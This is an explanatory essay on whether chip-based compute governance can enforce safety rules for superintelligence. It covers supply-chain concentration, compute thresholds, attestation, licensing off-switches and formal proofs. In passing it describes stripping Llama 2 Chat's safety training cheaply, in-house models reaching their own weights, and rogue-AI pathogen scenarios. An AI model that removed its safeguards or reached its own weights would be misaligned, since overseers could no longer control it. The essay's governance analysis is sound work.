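# Whether hardware controls can enforce safe superintelligence when compute and data are widely available

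## What would be enforced, and why through chips

Compute governance means steering or restricting artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling or monitoring the hardware it runs on. Governments already do some of this. The United States, for example, has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Some researchers want to go much further and use chips to enforce safety rules for superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Under such rules, a state might require developers to report large projects and test the results, require several parties to consent before a risky project starts, or forbid superintelligence until someone shows how to build it safely.

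Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so lawmakers cannot base a rule on how one is made. They need something they can measure in advance that tends to rise with dangerous ability. The usual candidate is the amount of computing that goes into a model.

### The basic terms

Compute means the computing work used to train or run an AI model, or the capacity to do that work. Its unit here is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point.

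Developers spend compute in two ways. In training, they build a model from data. The computer adjusts billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model predicts the data well. In inference, the developer or a customer runs the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. Both uses are large. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and training on one side and inference on the other, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI.)

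More compute has reliably produced better models. Researchers have measured this pattern in scaling laws, which show that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as compute, data and model size grow together. Developers acted on this by training with more compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute behind notable models doubled roughly every six months between 2010 and 2023. But scaling laws forecast prediction error much better than they forecast any particular skill, and a small specialised model can be dangerous too. Training compute is therefore a rough proxy for risk, and it works best for large general-purpose models.

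### Why chips rather than data or code

Besides compute, an AI project needs data and algorithms, which are both information. Once someone has published a dataset or a training method, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. The same is true of a model's weights, which a developer may publish, making the model "open-weight", or a hacker may steal. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, and Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy takes perhaps only a few dozen chips. They conclude that rules on the use of AI would come too late for the most severe risks, and that governments also have to watch how developers build models.

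Because chips are physical objects, a chip cannot do the same work for a second user while it works for the first, and whoever physically holds it can shut everyone else out by unplugging it. Officials can count chips and look up their speed. A large collection of them needs a warehouse, a cooling system and enough power that a utility company will notice. Talent, the remaining ingredient, has none of these properties, and civil liberties rightly limit a state's control over where researchers work and what they think about.

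The last advantage of chips, from a regulator's point of view, is that very few companies can make them.

### The supply chain

Here, an AI chip means a data-centre processor built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's H100, the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Making such a chip begins with lithography, in which a machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes EUV machines. Sastry and colleagues note that some analysts think chipmakers could produce high-end chips without EUV, though significantly less efficiently.

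The chip industry is important, but it buys few lithography machines. ASML sold 300 new ones of all types in 2025, down from 380 the year before (ASML, 2026). A rival would have a lot to reproduce. ASML's *Strategic report* lists 5,100 suppliers, and the company's chief executive describes almost ten years of work behind the newest EUV model.

Most companies that design AI chips own no factory and hire a contract manufacturer, or foundry. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC took 75% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research, with Samsung at 6% and China's SMIC at 5%. Another research firm, TrendForce, put TSMC's share at 72.5% one quarter earlier, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These figures cover contract chips of every kind, including those in phones and cars, so they only indirectly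 indicate TSMC's share of AI chips. According to Sastry and colleagues, TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips in 2024. TSMC's technical lead is less secure than its market share. Intel and Samsung both had products of the newest "2-nanometre" generation on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026).

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Three companies make practically all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% for the second quarter of 2026 (the sum exceeds 100% because of rounding). Demand far exceeds what the three can make, and they cannot increase output quickly. Micron's two new plants in Idaho will open in 2027 at the earliest,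 according to *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

Chip design is somewhat less concentrated. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and that Google and Amazon, which design chips largely for their own data centres, account for much of the rest. Because chips differ greatly in speed, such estimates are generally given in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of an H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast, count as 2.3 million. The speeds are taken from paper specifications, and the chip counts from company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage. The upper end of Epoch's range for a chip type is usually about twice the lower end.

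Ownership of finished chips is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

China is the main exception to this, and it is trying to become a bigger one. Tom's Hardware reports that a third of the machines ASML sold in 2025 went there, for production lines that make older kinds of chip. The memory maker CXMT raised its share of the ordinary memory market from 4% to 10% in a year, according to Counterpoint Research. Chinese companies have delivered 1.65 million AI chips while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60%, according to Tom's Hardware. The chip count overstates China's computing power. Epoch AI rates Huawei's Ascend 910B at a little over a third of an H100, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, in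 Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Still, a government that wanted to control the whole supply of chips would need China's agreement for this part of it.

### Four points of control

Governments use export controls to restrict sales by forbidding companies to ship certain chips, or the machines that make them, to certain countries or buyers without a licence.

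A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, measured in FLOP, above which a law requires a developer to report, run safety tests or stop. Developers can work out a training run's total before it begins.

Checks on cloud customers would require companies that rent out chips over the internet to identify their large customers and tell a regulator about very large computing jobs. These checks are important because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud providers.

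Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions built into a chip that report on, limit or block its use. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes three. In the first, the chip answers timed signals from known servers so that officials can tell which country it is in. The second caps how many chips can exchange data at high speed. The third is a licence that the chip uses up as it works, and when the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops.

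The first three depend on a company, a customs officer or a cloud provider doing what the law requires. A hardware-enabled mechanism could keep working after the chip reaches someone who doesn't obey the law, which is why the idea attracts people who worry about rule-breakers. But it also has to withstand tampering by an owner who can open the case.

### How many chips a large run takes

Suppose a rule applies to training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, a figure of the size that lawmakers have used. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. It never sustains that speed, because it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. At 40% utilisation, a reasonable assumption for a well-run project, it performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the sum is:

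10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A developer could get those chip-days by running 29,000 H100s for 100 days. The chips alone would cost about $725 million at the $25,000 per H100 that Epoch AI uses. Sastry and colleagues cite a draw of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, so the whole installation would draw about 37 megawatts before cooling and networking. No hobbyist or ordinary criminal group can assemble that, and a company that did would struggle to keep it secret.

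The project is small, though, compared with the industry's resources. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. All of them together, at the same utilisation, would have finished this job in under two days. The largest training run on public record, for xAI's Grok 4, took about five times as much compute, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold around 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, about 700 times the 29,000 chips in the example. The stock has grown since, and the amount of new capacity coming into use doubles every nine months, by Epoch AI's latest figures.

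A threshold of this size is far more compute than most people could get and far less than the leading companies have. Whether chip controls can work between those two levels depends on what the controls are meant to achieve.

### Preventing, delaying, detecting

People arguing about chip controls often conflate three goals: preventing, delaying, and detecting a forbidden system. The later sections cover how each kind of evidence bears on all three, because a control can do well on one and badly on another.

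Prevention means that nobody builds the system. In the example, controls would have to stop everyone from obtaining 29,000 chips, whether by purchase, smuggling, rental, theft, domestic manufacture, or pooling smaller collections at many sites. If controls kept 99% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents in lawful use, the remaining 200,000 would still be enough for several such runs at once. A government can tolerate that much leakage with most regulated goods, but perhaps not with superintelligence, if one uncontrolled system is enough to do the damage.

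A chip control can be less strict if it only has to delay a training run. A developer who can get only 2,900 chips instead of 29,000 needs 1,000 days for the same run, or close to three years. A real developer would probably not wait that long, since chips and algorithms keep improving. CNAS points out in its discussion of export controls that a given dangerous ability requires less hardware over time, so a government that wants to keep that ability out of reach has to keep widening its controls, which burdens ordinary buyers more and more. Anyone who defends a chip control as a source of delay should therefore estimate how long the delay would last and explain what the time is for.

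Detection means that a government, or another party to an agreement, finds out about a project early enough to respond. Detection does not stop the project by itself, and the response is up to diplomats, courts or armies. For example, a location check has worked if it reveals that chips have reached a forbidden country, even though the chips may keep running there for years.

The physical bulk of AI helps most with detection. Using satellite images and building permits, and without any government powers, Epoch AI had by September 2026 mapped 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Sastry and colleagues point out that a state could hide a site underground or inside another industrial plant, though they expect concealment to raise the cost considerably. Even when inspectors find a data centre, they still have to determine what it is being used for. Most large data centres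 also do work unrelated to AI, and an inspector needs records from the owner or a report from the chips to know whether those chips are training a forbidden model.

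## The argument for hardware enforcement and the objection that rule-breakers ignore rules

The case for putting safety rules into chips starts from the worry that a careful company's design for a harmless superintelligence would protect nobody if a careless company, a hostile government or a terrorist group could build an unsafe one.

A government could respond by making the safe design compulsory. But a law about software binds only people who are willing to obey it, since anyone can copy software and alter the copy. Sastry and colleagues fear that restrictions on information would handicap those who obey the law and barely affect those who don't. They cite an experiment in which researchers spent $200 and used a single chip to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. Meta had put real effort into that training, but the altered model complied with the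 vast majority of harmful requests.

Chips are different because a supplier can withhold them. Someone who can't get the 29,000 H100s in the earlier example can't do the run, even if they're willing to break the law. The argument assumes that superintelligence will need chips on that scale. The trend suggests it will, but nobody can check until someone builds it, and some specialised systems have needed far fewer. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10^23 operations, according to Sastry and colleagues. About 29 H100s could do that in 100 days.

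Proponents conclude that enforcement belongs in the hardware. Export controls are laws, but they only have to bind ASML, TSMC, Nvidia and a few other companies that want to stay in business, so they don't depend on the rule-breaker's agreement. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are meant for the cases that export controls miss, where someone has smuggled the chips or bought them legally and then changed plans.

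### A chip that demands a proof

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro take the idea furthest. They wrote *Provably safe systems* (2023) soon after someone leaked the weights of a powerful Meta model within a week of academics getting access to it. They wanted a safeguard that would hold against an adversary much cleverer than its designers. In a December 2023 talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said that against such an adversary "trying is not enough". He and Omohundro propose using mathematical proof, because no intelligence, however great, can prove a false theorem.

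The proposal has two main parts. The first is proof-carrying code, a program that comes with a proof that it meets a formal specification (an exact mathematical statement of what the program must and must not do). The second is provably compliant hardware, a device that provably meets a specification. For an AI chip, the specification would be to run only proof-carrying code.

People would write the specification, with some help from AI. An AI that nobody needs to trust would then write the program and search for a proof that it meets the specification. Finding a proof is hard because the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length, but checking one is easy. A checker for Metamath, a formal system that can express nearly all of mathematics, takes about 300 lines of code. People would keep the AI away from the checker, and the chip would run the program only if the proof passed.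 Users would have to trust the checker, the chip and the specification, but they wouldn't have to understand the program or the proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro would extend this well beyond AI chips. In their example, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make the DNA and spreads the virus by drone. The design software, the data centre's chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drone would each require a proof of safety, so the group would have to get past all of them. Nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories would get these controls first, followed by AI chips and the factories that make them. They compare the system to drug approval, except that the hardware would enforce the rules and compliance would be "guaranteed not by fear of sanctions from a court".

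This answers the objection about rule-breakers directly. Someone who downloads an open-weight model still has to run it on something, and if all powerful hardware requires a proof, their intentions don't matter. But that condition is hard to meet, because none of the millions of AI chips already sold works this way, and they will keep running until they wear out or someone collects them.

Training is another difficulty. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that proof-carrying programs generally won't be neural networks, which are too messy to verify. They would use neural networks to discover useful methods and then translate those methods into ordinary code, though nobody has yet translated a large language model into verified code. But a neural network in training is an unproved program, so a chip that required a full safety proof couldn't train one. The designers would have to accept a weaker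 proof, for example that nothing can leave the data centre during training.

### What each kind of rule-breaker still needs

The objection that rule-breakers ignore rules holds when a ban applies to them directly. How strong it is against chip controls depends on what the rule-breakers need to get from someone else, which varies greatly among governments, criminals and companies.

A government can ignore almost any rule. Foreign law doesn't bind it, it can leave a treaty, and its spies can steal what its companies lack. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concedes that corporate security is unlikely to stop well-resourced state attackers, but adds that the stolen secrets might lag behind the frontier and that the thieves could guard them against spreading further. A government that steals these secrets also needs chips to use them. Most governments cannot make advanced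 AI chips, so a limited supply constrains them even when they ignore the law.

China is the hardest case. Chip companies say that if the United States refuses deals such as chip sales to the United Arab Emirates, China will offer the same ones. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agreed with her interviewer that China couldn't make the chips to do so. Chinese companies have since become substantial suppliers at home, though of weaker chips. Sastry and colleagues warn that cutting China off strengthens its incentive to build a supply chain free of American involvement, which would be extremely hard but would eventually put its chips beyond outside control. To the extent that China succeeds, the objection applies to controls that rely on scarce chips as well as to laws.

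The objection that rule-breakers ignore rules already applies to the United States, though people discuss that case less. The American government has plenty of chips and writes the rules. If it also holds the keys to a licensing system, the system won't stop the government's own project. Chip controls between the two leading powers therefore need either an agreement or some form of deterrence, such as a threat to sabotage a rival's project.

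Criminals and terrorists are much worse placed to build a frontier model. They can ignore the law, but they would still have to find enough chips for a large run and somewhere to power them, so scarcity is a good barrier against them. Hackers can take over other people's chips for a while, but Sastry and colleagues point out that the owner can easily expel them after noticing the intrusion.

Chip scarcity mostly stops being a barrier once somebody else has built the model and the weights have got out, because running a copy takes so few chips. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that the misuse of capable models for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons can no longer be detected now that they run on local hardware. In this situation the objection holds, because neither the law nor a shortage of chips would stop rule-breakers. Chip controls can keep superintelligence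 from criminals only if its builders keep the weights from them, or if it turns out to need far more hardware to run than today's models do.

Governments at least have a common interest in preventing non-state actors from misusing AI. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese participants in a long-running dialogue explore whether their countries could coordinate against such misuse. Some strategists propose deterrence between the great powers and non-proliferation aimed at rogue groups.

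Scarcity does little to stop the largest companies, since they already own most of the world's AI compute. But law works better on them than on anyone else, because they have known addresses, large assets and executives who want to avoid prison. A company trying to evade the rules would probably keep a run just under a threshold, describe it as something else or move it to a country with looser rules. It could also avoid rules about products by using a model only in-house. Sastry and colleagues think this could be more dangerous, since such a model may have easier access to private code and to its own weights.

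Governments can easily enforce the law against the companies closest to building superintelligence. This slightly weakens the usual argument for hardware enforcement, which is that the law can't reach rule-breakers. For these companies, hardware can add a check on whether they are telling the truth about what they run.

### If one evader is enough

Much of the urgency comes from the premise that a single unsafe superintelligence could endanger everyone. If that is right, a control has to stop every actor every year, and even a small chance of failure each year soon adds up.

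Let *p* be the chance that one actor evades the controls in a given year and completes a dangerous system. If *n* actors try for *t* years, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*)

If each actor had a 2% chance of success per year, a figure used only for illustration, one actor would have an 18% chance of succeeding within ten years. The chance that at least one actor succeeds in that time would be 45% with three actors and 98% with 20. Keeping that chance below 10% with 20 actors would require controls that hold each actor's yearly chance to about one in 1,900, and no known system of trade controls provides that level of assurance.

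The same formula also shows why reducing the number of capable actors is worth something. With 20 actors, the chance of at least one success passes one half in the second year, but with three it takes until the twelfth. Detection helps as well. Suppose inspectors find four out of five successful evaders early enough to stop them, so that the effective yearly chance falls to 0.4%:

| Chance of at least one dangerous system within ten years | 20 actors | 3 actors |
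|---|---|---|
| No detection (2% a year each) | 98% | 45% |
| Inspectors stop four in five (0.4% a year each) | 55% | 11% |

All these figures assume that the actors' chances are independent and stay the same from year to year, and neither assumption is likely to hold. A flaw in a widely used chip could let every actor evade the controls at once. In the extreme case, where all 20 actors succeed or fail together, the chance of any success is only 18%, but success then means 20 dangerous systems. An evader may also publish the method, which raises everyone else's chances. Better algorithms will also raise *p* over time unless the controls tighten to match.

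The premise that a single evader would be fatal is also open to dispute. It is most plausible if the evader's system could quickly overpower everybody else, including others with advanced AI. It is less plausible if the evader is several years behind, because defenders would have stronger systems. Sastry and colleagues point out that the compute needed for any particular ability falls over time, while the compute needed for the best models of the day has kept rising. A few large users are therefore likely to stay ahead as long as scaling keeps producing better models. One evader need not be fatal if what matters is being ahead, but it might be if a badly built system becomes uncontrollable at some fixed level of ability. In that case, the leaders' advantage would only help them reach that level first.

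### Limiting compute and guaranteeing safety

Even a perfect chip control would not determine which AI systems are safe. A chip can stop after a set number of operations, which requires only arithmetic. It can stop when a licence expires, but someone must decide who should get one. It can also run only when given a proof of safety, but someone must first define "safe" mathematically.

Critics of formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs, think this last task is hopeless for the dangers that matter most. Proofs are about symbols, and they apply to the world only as far as the symbols describe it correctly. Engineers formally checked the design of a computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, which ruled out certain design errors in the computer but proved nothing about the landing. A proof that a DNA synthesiser will never make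 anything harmful would need a mathematical account of which sequences harm people, and therefore of much of human biology.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an AI safety researcher, says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this amounts to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He likes verified software but doesn't regard it as a substitute for safety work, partly because systems restricted to it would be uncompetitive. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its research goals but describes sound models of how AI affects its surroundings as still hard to build.

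In reply to this criticism, Omohundro argues that formal methods are rare today because they are laborious, and that AI will soon make them easy to use. He has been largely right about finding proofs, since AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs of major theorems. He also argues that physicists already have a complete formal account of everything in ordinary experience, so nothing in principle prevents a formal model of the physical world. This argument is weaker, because knowing the laws that atoms obey doesn't let anyone calculate what a new virus will do to a patient.

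His best reply is that the aim can be more modest. Proofs that a program has no memory errors, that a server doesn't leak its keys, or that nobody can log in without a password are useful even if nobody has defined "don't harm humans". Rules for dangerous equipment could begin as machine-readable versions of the ones that biohazard laboratories follow now. This answers much of the criticism but guarantees less, because proving that a program is secure against attack is a different task from proving that it will never harm something else. The program might send a sequence of innocent-looking messages that happens to crash a hospital's server, so a proof that it does no harm would have to cover that server as well.

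Using AI to help write specifications can introduce errors. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that automatic translation from plain language into formal rules often gets the meaning wrong, even though the grammar is usually right. A valid proof can then show that a system meets the wrong specification. The survey also reports a study in which blocking most of an AI agent's unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safely completed task.

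Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a purely mathematical limit as well. A gatekeeper reads a program and must decide whether it will ever perform a forbidden action. Suppose the program searches for the solution to a puzzle and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a gatekeeper who could certify every safe program could also recognise every unsolvable puzzle of this kind. Mathematicians have known since Alan Turing's work in the 1930s that no procedure can do that. Watching a program will eventually expose any forbidden action, but no set of checkable rules can clear all the programs that never perform one.

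This is less of a problem than it seems for a chip that rejects any program without a proof. The chip will reject some harmless programs, which is inconvenient but not dangerous. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can still use a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. Omohundro makes the same point more informally, saying that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary programs because they can design programs to be verified.

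The theorem is a stronger objection to the claim that proof is the *only* path to safety. Tegmark and Omohundro reason that real computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a superintelligence may find. Pérez-Acle confirms that a time limit makes every such question decidable in principle. But for some programs, any checker that is always right takes about as long as running the program for the whole period. In practice, a missing proof may only mean that searching for one would take too long.

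The surviving part of the argument is especially useful for chip controls. The rule "this chip stops when its licence runs out" describes how circuits behave, so engineers have a reasonable chance of formalising it, although they also have to deal with owners who physically attack the chip. But a chip that meets this specification perfectly will train a dangerous model as readily as a harmless one if the licence is valid, so whoever issues the licences must still judge what is safe.

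### Who holds the keys

A licence issuer is an attractive target because anyone who steals the keys, or finds a flaw in the mechanism, might be able to shut down data centres that hospitals, banks and armies depend on. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that remote kill switches can introduce security risks of this kind. Tegmark and Omohundro, who suggest chips that erase their keys or disable themselves when someone tampers with them, note that an attacker could also trigger this defence on purpose to put the hardware out of action.

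Foreign buyers have their own reason to object, because a control that another government can operate looks to them like a back door. The security expert Bruce Schneier noted one such complaint in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*. Whether or not that accusation was fair, a chip with an official remote switch would give every customer the same worry and a stronger reason to buy elsewhere.

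Designers can reduce the risk from hacking by limiting what the mechanism can do. If someone hacks a chip that only reports its location, the owner loses some privacy but the data centre keeps running. However, such a chip can't stop anyone from breaking the rules. For stronger controls, designers could require several parties to approve a shutdown, so that one stolen key isn't enough to trigger it, but the shutdown may then come too late.

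The same keys raise a political problem that many critics consider more serious. Whoever holds them decides who may use computing power, an increasingly important resource. Sastry and colleagues, who favour compute governance, warn that companies might capture the regulator and use it against their competitors. They also note that centralised power has often entrenched inequality, suppressed dissent and produced bad economic decisions. The stakes are higher with superintelligence, because a government that can deny it to everyone else may be tempted to build it for itself.

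They reply that the controls should be narrow. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so a rule could leave phones, laptops and games consoles alone. If researchers can make the necessary privacy technology work, a regulator might also learn only whether a computation complied with the rules. They propose that governments periodically review the list of controlled chips and accept procedural limits on their own powers. Tegmark and Omohundro would go further and build the limits into secure hardware, with a rule that fixes how people may vote to change the other rules.

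These measures are sensible, but most of them are rules that last only as long as the government respects them, so the objection about rule-breakers applies to governments too. A requirement that several rival states each hold a key is sturdier because no single state can waive it, but it needs an agreement that doesn't exist. Defenders of chip controls can fairly add that power wouldn't be spread evenly without them either, since one of the largest AI companies might build superintelligence first and answer to nobody.

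### Resilience as an alternative

Some critics argue that if dangerous AI will spread whatever governments do, it is better to focus on making society less vulnerable to it, a strategy they call resilience. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are its best-known advocates. They regard AI as a "normal technology", more like electricity than a new species, and prefer conventional defences to exceptional government powers.

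The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* uses nuclear weapons to illustrate the burdens such powers can bring. Controlling those weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it was workable only because they depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. How strongly this comparison counts against chip controls depends on the task, because chips are also a physical bottleneck for training a frontier model but hardly one for running a copy of a finished model.

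In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner also disagrees with non-proliferation on this point, though she accepts that chips are scarce. She considers the common argument that AI will make mass attacks easier and that there are enough would-be attackers to make its spread intolerable. She proposes using "adaptation buffers" instead, the time between when a dangerous ability first appears in leading models and when it reaches cheap ones that anyone can run. Software companies could use this time to fix vulnerabilities, and laboratories could use it to screen orders for DNA. She considers this more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the spread permanently.

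Others have reached similar conclusions from different starting points. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, observe that controlling who develops AI gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) calls for defensive AI that recognises phishing, card fraud or a malicious DNA design in real time. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* argues that adversaries' access to compute matters less and less, and that the important thing is to protect the systems already in use.

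Resilience has a clear advantage against criminals with a copied model, because it doesn't depend on where they got it. But resilience takes time to build, and chip controls are one way to provide some. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on development, and Toner's buffers would be longer if attackers had to wait longer for capable hardware. Some resilience measures also rely on physical scarcity, as chip controls do. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) proposes monitoring bioengineering equipment, because many of the worst scenarios involve a rogue AI making a pathogen, which would require such equipment.

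The disagreement is sharpest over superintelligence. Defenders can prepare for phishing or a known family of viruses because they have some idea of what is coming. They have much less idea of what a system that outperforms the best humans at nearly everything would try, and it might find gaps in their defenses faster than they could close them. People who expect such a system to arrive suddenly will accept a good deal of intrusive control to prevent it. But if someone expects AI to improve in steps, with defenders getting each new model at least as early as attackers, they have good reason to think preparation is the better investment.

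## Engineering studies of chips that report, limit or refuse work

A rule built into a chip can constrain an unwilling owner only if the owner can't switch it off. Engineers have proposed several ways to stop owners from doing so, and nearly all rely on digital signatures.

A digital signature uses a pair of linked numbers called keys. Whoever holds the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check who signed it and whether someone has altered it since. A chip can use its own private key to sign reports about itself, and a regulator's public key to check orders and ignore any that the regulator hasn't signed.

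### Signed reports

Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity, its state or what it runs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a chip could use attestation to report its computing work. The chip creates a pair of keys in a protected area and gives the public key to the verifier before measurement starts. It then records its own activity and signs the record with the private key, which never leaves the protected area. A valid signature shows the verifier that the record came from that chip.

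Much of this technology is already in use. Google uses it to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, according to CNAS, and video game companies use a related device to catch cheats. Nvidia's H100 has keys fused into it at the factory and can check that Nvidia has signed its firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip. But Nvidia designed these features to let cloud customers trust a rented machine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes them as limited to a single chip, while a large training run uses thousands.

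Attestation doesn't stop an owner from running forbidden software. The chip keeps working, and the verifier receives either an incriminating report or no report. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out that a developer can use other software that keeps no record. Attestation is therefore most useful to an owner who wants to prove good behaviour. It puts pressure on other owners only if the regulator knows which chips they have and treats a missing report as suspicious.

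A chip can attest that a certain model used a certain amount of compute, but not that the result was harmless, as *Resourced Authority* (2026) explains. Someone, usually the manufacturer, also has to vouch that a key belongs to a genuine chip. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) concludes that attestation shifts trust to the manufacturer, the verifier and the people who manage the keys. That may be good enough for an American regulator checking Nvidia chips in Texas, but a Chinese inspector would have less reason to accept Nvidia's word.

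### Counting the operations

To enforce a compute threshold, a regulator needs to know the total compute used in a training run. The H100 chip already counts its operations, memory traffic and power use. O'Gara and colleagues list several quantities that a governance meter could track. If it tracks only one, clock cycles are a good choice because they are easy to count and hard to falsify.

Adding up the counts from thousands of chips is harder because they pass results back and forth. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back with a total of 3,000. If chip A adds that total to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000 operations.

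Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each chip keep a list of how much compute every contributing chip has done. The chip sends the list with its data, and the receiving chip compares it with its own list and keeps the higher figure for each chip. The sum of these figures is the amount of compute that could have influenced the result, and the chip can sign it. A list for a million chips takes about 30 megabytes, which is little compared with the data such chips exchange.

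A developer could try to cheat by stopping just below the limit, saving the partly trained model and loading it into a "new" run as ordinary data. To counter this, the meter could block incoming data until an auditor has explained it or a waiting period has passed. With a limit of 10^26 operations and a three-month wait, a developer who wanted 10^27 would need ten runs in a row, with waits totaling more than two years. The delay would be useful, but honest developers would also have to wait unless an auditor had cleared their data.

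Regulators can also look for AI training from outside the chip. Ansari reports that software using signs such as power consumption and network traffic identified training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But the people running those jobs weren't trying to hide them, and nobody has systematically tested the method on people who are.

### Licences that run out

In a licensing scheme, the chip meters its work and slows down or stops when it has done the amount its licence permits, until it receives a new licence. The regulator signs each licence with its private key, and the chip checks the signature using a public key stored in memory that the owner can't change. Each licence names one chip and carries a serial number, so the owner can't copy it to other chips or use it twice. In a version from the think tank RAND that Ansari describes, the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance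 when the licence runs out.

Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence, a scheme called Intel On Demand. It is a precedent for the licensing part of hardware controls, but weaker evidence that the controls would be secure, since Intel's customers had much less to gain from defeating the scheme than a government that wants a superintelligence would.

The engineer James Petrie has worked out two versions of a licensing control for AI chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes one that uses new firmware on existing chips, which makes it quick to introduce. But owners could save up licences and keep using their chips for some time after the regulator stopped issuing them, and they might be able to defeat the firmware by physically attacking the chip.

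Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes something sturdier for new chips. Designers would scatter thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip and give each block control of a simple but necessary task, such as adding numbers or routing data. The blocks would work as follows:

1. When the chip is turned on, each block starts with a usage allowance of zero.
2. The block generates a long random number, which the owner forwards to the licensing authority.
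3. The authority signs a licence for that particular number and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and increases its allowance.
5. The allowance falls by one with each operation, and the block stops its part of the chip when the allowance reaches zero.

An old licence doesn't work because it doesn't match the new random number. The authority doesn't need to send an "off" signal, so the design works even on a hidden chip with no internet connection. An owner who wants to use the chip without a licence has to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie's design is meant to reverse the usual problem in security, where the defender has to prevent every attack and the attacker needs only one success.

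The blocks would take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that makes 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the share taken by 10,000 blocks is:

(10,000 × 40,000) ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block would be enough once each block had its own defences against physical attack. The criticism is fair, but the chip has room for larger blocks. Even if each block needed five times as many transistors, all 10,000 would take up only 2.5% of the chip. Space is therefore unlikely to decide whether manufacturers adopt the design. They have better reasons to hesitate, because the blocks complicate the chip's layout and a flaw in them could stop lawful work.

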